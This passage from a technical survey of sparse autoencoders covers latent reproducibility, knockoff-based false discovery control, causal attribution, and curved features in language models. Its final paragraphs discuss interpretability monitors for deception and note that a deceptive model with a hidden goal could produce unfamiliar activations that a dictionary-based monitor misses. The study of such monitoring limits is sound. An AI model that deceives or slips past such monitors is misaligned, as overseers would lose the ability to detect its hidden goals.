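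The studies differ on which design is most reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents in an L1 SAE with about 62 active latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with 64. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above L1, but their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average and may explain much of the disagreement.

Latents with similar atoms do not always have similar activations either. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that two latents can have identical atoms but never be active on the same token, or orthogonal atoms but perfectly proportional activations, even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly. In practice, latents with similar atoms often do have similar activations. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations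 of matched latents at k = 64. But Nelson and colleagues showed that whole codes can differ even when the dictionaries agree.

### What disagreement shows

If two atoms for the same feature have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.7, the angle between them is about 46°. At least one of them is therefore about 23° or more from the feature's true direction, so its cosine similarity to that direction is at most about 0.92.

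A missing counterpart is weaker evidence of error, because both runs may be correct but incomplete. If a model had 437,000 equally common features and each SAE perfectly learned a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30% of their features, as was found for Llama. This explanation does not fit Pythia, for which Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% would lack a match in all eight (0.58⁸), but about 35% did. Some latents seem to reappear in almost every run and others in almost none. Those that almost never reappear could still include real features if the model has very many rare ones.

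Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split on GPT-2, where about 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of runs. With longer training, this share fell to about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Removing these unstable latents hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower frequency. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

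Together, the unstable latents occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane reliably, but a given latent from it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Codes for so many features in one plane need not be unique, so each run can learn a different set of directions. This result is a reason to trust the subspace more than the individual atoms, though it doesn't prove that the unstable latents of GPT-2 arise in the same way.

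### What agreement shows

Agreement between runs rules out accidents of one run, but not errors that all runs share. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, so it would score 100% on a test that varied only the seed, although few of its components matched when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg changed the data. Well-trained SAEs would likewise agree on the wrong dictionary when one with a composite reconstructs better than the correct one, as in the earlier two-feature example.

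Choosing k by reproducibility risks setting it too low. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable TopK latents fell from 62% to 50% as k rose from 32 to 80, so this criterion would lead to a low value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 distorts the atoms. L1 SAEs also do well on reproducibility, although an L1 penalty provably rewards absorption.

Song and colleagues offer evidence from synthetic data that agreement tracks correctness. When the SAE had the right number of latents, both agreement between runs and similarity to the true features were about 0.97 for TopK. With twice as many latents as features, similarity was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. With a tenth as many latents as features, similarity was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. When the two measures differed in these tests, agreement was lower, so it understated correctness. But within each test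 the features were equally common and occurred in random combinations. The tests therefore left out the feature hierarchies that cause absorption, an error that runs can share and that agreement would not reveal.

A control experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2 better supports using reproducibility as a test. SAEs trained on its activations had few stable latents, but automated descriptions of those latents still scored well. So stable latents depend on something the model learned, even if they combine several of its features.

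### A stability protocol for dictionaries

A closer counterpart of stability selection would work as follows:

1. Set aside some documents, train a reference SAE on them, and treat its latents as a fixed list of candidates.
2. Split the remaining documents into random halves many times. Splitting by document keeps related tokens together, so the halves are closer to independent.
3. Train an SAE on each half with new initial weights and a new data order.
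4. Count a reference latent as selected if the new SAE has a latent with a similar atom and similar activations on held-out text.
5. Report each latent's selection frequency at several thresholds, together with how often the latent is active.

Shah and Samworth's theorem applies again when the reference list is fixed. Suppose that 1,600 of 16,384 reference latents have at most a 5% chance of reappearing, about the proportion that Gerasimov and colleagues found across seeds. On average, at most 80 of them would have a match in any one half, and at most 5 would survive at π = 0.9. The bound does not limit latents that are reproducible but wrong, so the protocol should also use synthetic data with known hierarchies to measure how often these survive.

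To support claims about what a model uses, matching should also compare the latents' effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass such a test and how many have similar atoms. One-to-one matching can also miss a latent that another run has split in two. Suvorikova and colleagues allow for this by dividing each latent's activity among several counterparts, and they give confidence intervals for the result.

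Nobody seems to have published the full procedure for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues had enough runs but changed only the initial weights. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg varied the text, but their selections mostly overlapped and they used embedding models. Suvorikova and colleagues held the trained SAEs fixed, so their confidence intervals reflect only uncertainty from the evaluation documents. Compute is not the main obstacle for small models, since the 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, at a billion tokens each, took about as much training as 50 pairs of halves would need.

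A researcher with only one SAE can roughly predict which of its latents would reappear in a run with a different seed. Lim and colleagues predicted this stability from six statistics of a single run, and their classifier ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's atom was to its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, latents in crowded regions were more stable. The latents most likely to reappear may therefore also be among the hardest to tell apart on a given token.

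## Knockoffs and false discovery control for latents that explain a concept

A researcher with a trained SAE often wants to know which latents carry a particular concept, such as positive sentiment. This can be posed as a regression in which the observations are labelled texts and the variables are the latents' activations, perhaps averaged over tokens. Selection then depends on how the activations correlate across texts, and no longer directly on the angles between atoms. Two latents with orthogonal atoms can be almost interchangeable if they are active on the same texts.

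### Ranking latents one at a time

The simplest method scores each latent separately, for example by its correlation with the label, and keeps the top few. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) points out that we usually want to know whether a latent adds information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, which these scores don't measure. Suppose the label is a film review's verdict, and reviewers who call a film "awful" also tend to use exclamation marks. A latent for exclamation marks will then score well, even if it adds no information once we know whether the "awful" latent is active. More data won't fix this, because the correlation is real and will only become more statistically significant.

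Scoring each latent separately can also miss relevant ones. Suppose a review is negative exactly when it contains a negation or a negative word, but not both ("bad" and "not good", but not "not bad"). If each occurs in half of the reviews, independently of the other, then the latents for negation and for negative words are each uncorrelated with the label, although together they determine it.

Even when the latents are independent, the relevant ones add noise to every other latent's score. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) calculates this noise for k relevant variables with the same coefficient M and no other source of noise. With n observations, relevant variables score about M on average and irrelevant ones about zero, both with a standard deviation of M√((k − 1)/n). With 4,096 texts and 32,768 latents, 129 of them relevant, the highest-scoring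 irrelevant latent would outscore roughly a tenth of the relevant ones. With 500 relevant latents, it would outscore most of them.

Other scores also have problems. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ranking latents by how often they are active selected latents that were always active, all with "the" as their top token. Another score divides a token's frequency when the latent is active by its overall frequency. If a latent is active on every occurrence of a rare token, this ratio equals the total number of tokens divided by the number on which the latent is active. In a million tokens, if such a latent is active on five tokens, it scores 200,000 whether the rare token occurred once or five times.

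### False discoveries on the Lasso path

The Lasso fits all latents together, so it can leave out the exclamation mark latent once the "awful" latent explains the label. But it can still select false variables early, even under very favourable conditions. Su and colleagues simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had strong, equal effects. Ordinary least squares ranked all 200 above the rest. As the Lasso's penalty decreased, it selected an average of only about 32 true variables before the first false one. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of its selections were false.

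The cause is again the residual left by shrinkage, which acts as noise. This noise grows with the effects, so stronger effects don't help. Su and colleagues prove that when a fixed fraction of the variables is relevant, finding any given proportion of them means accepting at least a certain proportion of false discoveries, even if the data contain no noise. Best-subset selection can avoid this trade-off if the effects are strong enough.

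The size of the problem depends heavily on how many latents are relevant. For 4,096 texts and 32,768 independent latents, their formula gives a minimum false discovery proportion that is negligible when finding all of 129 relevant latents, about 1% for all of 250, and about 33% for all of 500. A narrow concept may therefore be safe from this error, but a broad one like sentiment may not be.

### Common factors

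Latents are not independent across texts, of course. Long reviews, for instance, probably activate many latents more than short ones do, and reviews of horror films activate a whole group of related latents. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, study variables that share a few common factors in this way. Their model is

x = Bf + u,

where x is the list of variables for one observation, f holds the factors, B determines how strongly each variable depends on each factor, and u is what is specific to each variable.

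A shared factor can break the irrepresentable condition. Suppose ten relevant latents, all with positive effects, each have a correlation of 0.5 with a factor, an irrelevant latent has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and the latents are related only through this factor. The relevant latents then have a correlation of 0.25 with each other and 0.4 with the irrelevant one. The irrelevant latent's value in the condition is 10 × 0.4/(1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 1.23, above the limit of 1. The Lasso can't select exactly the right latents because the irrelevant latent measures the shared factor better than any single relevant latent does.

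Fan and colleagues' method has two steps. The first estimates the factors by principal component analysis and subtracts their contribution from every variable. The second regresses the response on the remainders u and the factors f together, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients of u only. This works because a regression on x can be rewritten as

βᵀx = (Bᵀβ)ᵀf + βᵀu,

so the coefficients of u are the original coefficients β. In the example, the remainders are uncorrelated, and the irrelevant latent's value falls from 1.23 to zero. The method selects consistently under fairly mild conditions, and Fan and colleagues find that it costs nothing when the variables were only weakly correlated to begin with.

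Factor adjustment would probably help with influences that affect many latents, such as length and topic. It would do little about two nearly identical latents, or about a narrow latent that is active only when a broader one is, because a few factors can't describe thousands of separate local relationships. It also doesn't estimate how many of the selected latents are false discoveries.

### How knockoffs work

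The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected proportion of selected variables that are false. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced a way to limit the FDR in linear regression with at least as many observations as variables. Candès and colleagues extended the method to any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the response, but their extension requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the variables.

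This tradeoff suits SAEs because, even when labels are scarce, anyone with the model can run it on unlabelled text and collect as many latent activations as they like.

The method gives each latent a fake copy, called a knockoff, to compete against:

1. Generate the copies without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged.
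2. Fit one model, such as the Lasso, to the latents and copies together. For each latent, compute W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its copy.
3. Choose a target rate q. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most q. Select the latents with W ≥ t.

A proper knockoff of the exclamation mark latent has the same correlation with the "awful" latent as the original does, so it looks just as promising. Shuffling the latent's activations between texts would not produce a valid knockoff, because it would destroy that correlation and the original would easily score higher than the shuffled copy.

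If the latents follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, one can draw the copies for a text with activations x from a Gaussian with mean x − SΣ⁻¹x and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, where S is a diagonal matrix that controls how much each copy differs from its original. Each copy then has the same covariance with every other latent as its original does, and its covariance with its original is the original's variance minus the corresponding entry of S.

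The threshold works because an irrelevant latent and its copy are interchangeable, so the latent's W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of irrelevant latents with W above t is therefore about the same as the number with W below −t, which the researcher can count. If 100 latents have W above t and 9 have W below −t, the estimated proportion of false selections is (1 + 9)/100, or 10%.

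The guarantee holds at any sample size if the copies are valid and the texts are independent draws from one population, but it doesn't ensure that the method finds many relevant latents. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that the power to detect relevant variables depends on the statistic that compares originals with copies. Power also depends on how different the copies can be from the originals. If two latents have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the entries of S can be at most 0.1 when they are equal, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. This makes it hard for a relevant latent to score clearly higher than its copy.

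### Sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 items from a standard set of film reviews labeled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated Gaussian knockoff copies of them, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure selected 129 latents, all with W of at least 0.158.

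The procedure could have chosen that threshold only if at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, compared with the 129 it selected. This imbalance is the main evidence that many of the selected latents are associated with sentiment.

Other evidence in the paper is weaker. Selecting latents with high W guarantees a gap between selected and rejected latents. Enkhbayar reports that the average W of selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute W of rejected ones, and the standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was 1.79. If W were pure Gaussian noise, taking the top quarter would still give a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training data, so it doesn't show how well the latents predict new labels.

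Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents are noise or spurious correlations. FDR control doesn't support this, because it limits false selections, not misses. In the paper's own results, W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. Irrelevant latents should be split about evenly, so at least 150 or so of the positive ones are probably relevant, more than the 129 selected. FDR control also doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these particular 129 latents are false. The guarantee concerns the average over repeated datasets and random copies, and any one list can be worse. The experiment used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the list would change with new copies. Methods that combine several draws of the copies, much as stability selection combines subsamples, can reduce this variation.

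### Gaussian copies of sparse latents

Most SAE latents are exactly zero on most texts, whereas a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. One of Enkhbayar's strongest latents was active on only 5% of inputs. Its Gaussian copy can match its mean and correlations, but not its zeros on the other 95%.

Such a mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose latent A has little effect on sentiment until it is strongly active. Latent B is active only when A is strong, and adds no information about sentiment once we know A. A linear model will still use B to approximate A's nonlinear effect. A correct copy of B would be equally useful, but a Gaussian copy reproduces only B's linear correlation with A, so B outperforms its copy and looks relevant.

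The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that the FDR increases only slightly if the assumed distribution is close to the true one. The measure of closeness is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite when a variable is often exactly zero and the assumed distribution gives exact zeros probability zero. The bound therefore gives no protection here. In a simulation from *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), the data came from a mixture of three Gaussians. Copies based on a single Gaussian gave an FDR of 0.56 at a target of 0.2, while copies based on a fitted mixture gave 0.18.

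More encouragingly, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, prove that Gaussian copies control the FDR in large samples for certain statistics that depend only on means and covariances. In their tests on HIV mutation data, which are far from Gaussian, the FDR stayed near or below its target in almost all cases. But the proof doesn't cover Enkhbayar's penalised logistic regression, and Fan, Gao and colleagues conjecture that statistics using other properties of the data need copies that match those properties too.

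*Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) offers a way to make better knockoff copies of counts that are mostly zero. It models each variable's zeros explicitly and links the variables through a Gaussian copula, which describes their dependence separately from their individual distributions. A similar model could give each latent a probability of being zero and a distribution for its positive activations. A researcher could check this model by simulating labels from a known set of latents and counting the false discoveries.

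### Choosing the candidates

Enkhbayar reduced 32,768 latents to 512 because estimating the covariance reliably requires more observations than variables. This step ignored the labels, so it doesn't by itself invalidate the FDR guarantee. But the guarantee then concerns whether a latent carries information about sentiment beyond the other 511 candidates, not beyond the rest of the SAE. If the "awful" latent wasn't among the 512, the exclamation mark latent could be a legitimate discovery.

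Average activation is also a poor guide to relevance. Six of the ten latents with the highest W were active on more than 65% of inputs, and latents for specific judgements may have been active too rarely to qualify. *RANK* (2017) proposes a more flexible approach, which uses half of the data to estimate the distribution and choose candidates, and the other half for the knockoff test. Researchers can then use the labels in the first half to look for relevant latents without biasing the test. With SAEs, they could estimate the covariance from unlabelled text, leaving more labelled text for the other steps.

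### What counts as a true discovery

In the knockoff framework, a latent is irrelevant if the label is independent of it given all the other candidates. Selecting any other latent counts as a true discovery. This definition does not involve the model's features, and it can differ from what a researcher means by the right latent.

In absorption, for example, if the label is whether a word starts with S, the "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent that absorbs it are both relevant. Knockoffs could correctly select both, even though the first is a faulty detector and the second mixes two features. By contrast, if two latents are duplicates that always have the same activation, both count as irrelevant because each is redundant given the other, even if either alone would predict the label perfectly.

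A label may also be reliably associated with something other than the intended concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that latents chosen by contrasting reasoning text with other text may respond to surface cues. If those cues are more common in the reasoning examples, a latent that detects them is a true discovery by the knockoff definition. Only balancing the cues between the two groups of examples can rule it out.

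### Evidence from sparse probing

Sparse probing tests how well a few latents predict a label, so it is variable selection judged by prediction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports the largest comparison. As Peng and colleagues summarise it, the study used 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the activations, including when data were scarce, labels were noisy or one class was rare.

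Scarce data should have favored SAEs. If a single latent matched each concept, a classifier would only have to find that latent, which takes far fewer examples than learning a direction in thousands of dimensions. The results suggest that SAEs often don't have such a latent, or that a few examples aren't enough to find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers with five latents were much more accurate than those with one, which also suggests that the information is often spread over several latents. Good accuracy doesn't show that the classifiers used the right five latents.

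### From predicting a label to changing behaviour

Enkhbayar's labels came from people, so the selected latents show that Pythia's activations contain information about sentiment, but not that Pythia uses it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance. Replacing the human labels with Pythia's own outputs would test whether the latents are associated with its behaviour, but still not whether they cause it.

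*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why with a simple example. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More generally, we can learn from ordinary text how the output varies only along the directions in which activations vary. Two models could give the same output for every observed activation and still give different outputs when an intervention moves activations outside those directions. No statistic computed only from the observed activations and outputs, including a knockoff statistic, can distinguish the two models.

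Researchers with access to the model can compute its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues multiply this gradient by the change that an intervention makes and average over prompts, a quantity they call attribution. They tested it on 11 tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic, and compared it with the slope of a regression of the output on a latent's score at the final token:

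| Model | Attribution as a share of the regression slope (median) | Ablation sign correct, gradient | Ablation sign correct, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether setting a latent to zero would raise or lower the output. The regression scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no change for about a third of the latents, nearly all of which were never active at the final token. That makes this particular regression an easy baseline to beat, but the gap in the first column is too large to explain this way. The results of small steering experiments were close to the attributions but had almost no relationship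 to the slopes.

The candidate latents in the first column came from a test that allows for dependence between latents, followed by a standard FDR correction, so controlling false discoveries did not make the regression slopes good predictions of causal effects. It may still have helped to find useful latents. In three of the four models, removing the latents with the highest attributions changed the output on new prompts more than removing those chosen by the FDR-controlled test, but on Gemma 2 2B the FDR-controlled choice had the larger effect. However, attribution describes only small changes, and failed for most latents when steering reached five times their maximum observed activation.

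Researchers can also apply error control to interventions. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera runs paired tests with and without each latent and summarises the evidence as an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the latent has no effect. To select 100 of 512 latents at an FDR of 10%, each must have an e-value of at least 512/(100 × 0.1), or 51.2. This rule is valid however the latents depend on one another and whenever researchers stop collecting data. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) develops similar methods for causal claims about other parts of a model.

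A study could use knockoffs to narrow thousands of latents to a short list, then ablate each latent on the list on new prompts. The ablations would support a claim that removing a latent changes the output on similar prompts. A latent that mixes two features could still pass, since removing either feature might be enough to change the output.

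## Selection when no sparse linear model is true

Support recovery theorems assume that a true support exists, meaning that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions plus noise. Some of what a language model represents may not have that form. Statisticians often fit models they believe to be false, and have worked out what a selected set of variables means in that case.

### Guarantees without a true support

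Let an activation be x = f + ε, where ε is noise and f can be any vector at all. If ẑ is the Lasso's code, the argument behind the slow-rate bound gives

‖Dẑ − f‖² ≤ ‖Dz − f‖² + 4λ‖z‖₁ for every code z,

provided λ is at least the noise's largest inner product with any atom. This is an oracle inequality. The oracle is someone who knows f and chooses the z that makes the right-hand side smallest, so the Lasso predicts almost as well as the best compromise between accuracy and a small code. (The oracle property, by contrast, presupposes a true support.)

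*Sparsity oracle inequalities for the Lasso* (Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp, 2007) proved oracle inequalities in which the extra term depends on the number of nonzero coefficients in the oracle's code. They hold even when there are far more variables than observations. *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008) extended such results to a wider class of dictionaries. Like the earlier prediction bounds, these inequalities don't limit which atoms the Lasso selects.

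### What a coefficient means in a wrong model

A coefficient still has a definite meaning once someone has chosen a set of variables. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) defines the coefficients by projection, as those of the linear combination of the chosen variables that comes closest to the expected response. This definition doesn't require the model to be true, but it gives a variable a separate coefficient in each set that contains it, so p variables can have as many as p·2^(p−1) coefficients.

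For example, take the point at 30° on a circle of radius 1. An atom at 0° has a coefficient of 0.87 if it is the only one chosen. Adding an atom at 45° lowers that to 0.37, whereas adding one at 90° leaves it at 0.87. Unless variables are orthogonal, their coefficients depend on which others are selected.

*High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models* (Bühlmann and van de Geer, 2015) distinguishes two situations that correspond to two of the selection tasks for dictionaries.

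Coding a single token is their fixed-design case. If the atoms span the whole space, some linear combination of them, with coefficients of either sign, always represents the activation exactly, so a linear model can't be wrong. But this representation isn't unique and needn't be sparse. In their simulations with 200 observations and 1,000 variables, the response was a nonlinear function of only five variables, but the exact linear representation with the smallest L1 norm used 200.

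Explaining a label from many texts is the random-design case. The coefficients describe the best linear prediction over the population of texts, and again they needn't be sparse even if the true relationship involves few variables. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, every variable with a nonzero coefficient is relevant to the true function, though relevant variables can also have coefficients of zero. SAE latents are far from Gaussian, so a researcher can't rely on a nonzero coefficient to show that a latent is relevant.

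*Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that the slopes of a least squares regression depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables if and only if the true response is nonlinear. Researchers can therefore check for nonlinearity by refitting an explanation on a different mix of texts and seeing whether the coefficients move by more than sampling error. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a narrow dataset can hide nonlinearity, because a linear approximation works better over a short range.

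### A feature on a circle

Suppose a feature's value is an angle, such as the time of year, and the model represents it as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has to approximate the circle with atoms whose coefficients can't be negative. Let M atoms be evenly spaced around the circle and all angles be equally common.

With one active latent, a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom has a squared error of sin²φ. The average over the circle is

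½ − M·sin(2π/M)/(4π),

which is close to π²/(3M²) when M is large. With two active latents, three atoms are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. (Two are not, because nonnegative combinations of them reach only the wedge between them.) The L1 norm of the code still falls as M grows:

| Atoms | Average squared error, one active latent | Average L1 norm, two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 1.65 |
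| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Adding atoms always improves one of the two measures, and no number of atoms is the true one. Their positions are also arbitrary, because rotating the whole set changes neither column. If two training runs each learned four atoms and the sets differed by a 45° rotation, every atom would still have a counterpart in the other set with a cosine similarity of 0.71. At the usual threshold of 0.7, every atom would count as matched, even though there was no correct set to find.

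A single atom can look right when the data cover only a narrow range. An atom in the middle of the range leaves 2.3% of the squared length unexplained if the training text covers a 30° arc, but 50% if it covers a half-circle.

### Evidence for features with several dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that don't occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way and dog breeds in the second, but a circle isn't reducible in either way.

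Engels et al. searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE atoms with high cosine similarity and plotting the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. To find out whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 problems correctly.

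The weekday circle is a less clear example than it seemed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested whether positions between the days carry meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas equally large steps in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

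They also tested prompts that left it open which of two days was meant, and the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, not around the circle. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words. So a dictionary with one latent per day, plus something for what the days have in common, might be close to right. Gupta and colleagues note that the result may not extend to quantities that really are continuous, and the finding that the seven directions share a plane still holds.

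Character counting provides stronger evidence for a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear regression on the activations after the first layers still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that a feature has a single direction.

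The extra dimensions let the model place 150 distinguishable counts along a curve, which keeps the vectors similar in length and the counts well apart. A straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. An attention head (a component that compares tokens) can also rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. When the researchers replaced the activation's position within the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count, this changed whether the model broke the line.

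### What dictionaries do with curves

In Haiku, ten dictionary features cover the counting curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at a time. They reconstruct the curve well, with slight kinks near the atoms. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar features, so the choice of atoms may be less arbitrary in practice than on a perfectly symmetrical circle. But describing the curve with these features replaces a few facts about one curve with many facts about ten features and their interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

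Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Ideally, a small fixed group of atoms would span the subspace that contains a concept's curve. They prove that sparse coding finds such a group if the dictionary contains one and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), the same condition that guarantees a unique k-sparse code. Trained dictionaries are more coherent than this, and none of the designs found compact groups. The variance explained kept rising well past the number of atoms needed to span the subspace. For years, most SAEs had some latents that were active on every tenth year, encoding the final digit, and others that encoded the decade.

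To reassemble a curve, a researcher must first identify its latents. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate colours, days and temperatures. Grouping by statistics of which latents are active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues recommend such grouping only as "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to several things at once.

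They also suggest that curves explain why dictionaries differ between runs and why steering with single latents is often unreliable. The first suggestion fits an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which SAEs reliably found a plane but not the same directions within it. Neither experiment shows how much of the instability in a real model comes from curves.

One way to recover a true support is to select subspaces instead of single directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models an activation as a sum of a few active features, each of which can take any value in its own small subspace. The true support is then a set of subspaces, but the usual SAE has no latent that represents a whole subspace.

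### Evidence for single directions

Many concepts seem to be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues consider it well established that one-dimensional features exist, and list examples from earlier work, including the truth of statements, positions on an Othello board, latitude, longitude and years of birth. Steering provides a different kind of evidence. When Anthropic amplified a single direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

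These results are more convincing for yes-or-no concepts than for quantities. The counting example shows that a linear regression can read a number almost perfectly from a curve, so a good linear readout of latitude doesn't show that the model stores latitude along a line. Successful steering shows that a direction is enough to produce an effect, but that direction could still be one of several in a larger feature.

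The latents that persisted across dictionary sizes in the experiments on atomic features are also weaker evidence here than they appear. If an SAE tiled a circle with eight atoms, any larger evenly spaced set would contain an atom within 22.5° of each, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so every atom would count as persistent. Matching latents by their activations is a stricter test, because the latents of a finer tiling are active on shorter arcs.

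Nobody knows what share of a language model's features are curved. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 atoms, Engels and colleagues found only a few irreducible features they could interpret, and were unsure whether others were absent or just hard to recognise. Bhalla and colleagues call curved features ubiquitous, but they deliberately tested concepts that vary continuously.

### Discovery or action

If a dictionary might not contain the model's own features, its usefulness depends on what happens when a latent is wrong. Peng and colleagues, whose position paper favours SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, point out that researchers can check a discovery without the dictionary. For example, if a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about surprise attract more readers, they can label headlines for surprise directly and test the claim on those labels. An unreliable latent then wastes some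 effort but doesn't invalidate the result.

Acting on a known concept has no such safeguard, since a faulty latent directly causes a missed detection or a bad edit. Simple methods are also strong competitors for both detection and steering. In one evaluation that Peng and colleagues describe, both prompting and fine-tuning steered a model towards chosen concepts better than an SAE did. They don't rule out using SAEs to act on known concepts, and they cite more recent work with better results.

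The counting study is a good example of discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking without dictionary features and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities the model doesn't cleanly represent. They then used the features to find the right quantities and confirmed the mechanism by intervening on subspaces.

The opposing view is that the most important AI safety applications are actions, such as monitoring a model for deception or removing a dangerous ability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding. Engels and colleagues say that a longer-term goal, turning a network's computations into programs that people can formally verify, requires the model's true variables.

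A monitor can work well on the texts that researchers tested without using any of the language model's own features. But when the linear model is wrong, its best coefficients depend on the data, and a deceptive language model in an unfamiliar situation may produce activations unlike any in the test. That is a good reason to want features that the language model itself uses. Discovery is also limited as an audit method, because checking the concepts that a dictionary proposes can expose false ones but can't reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no latent. Failing to find a latent for a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that the language model has no such goal.

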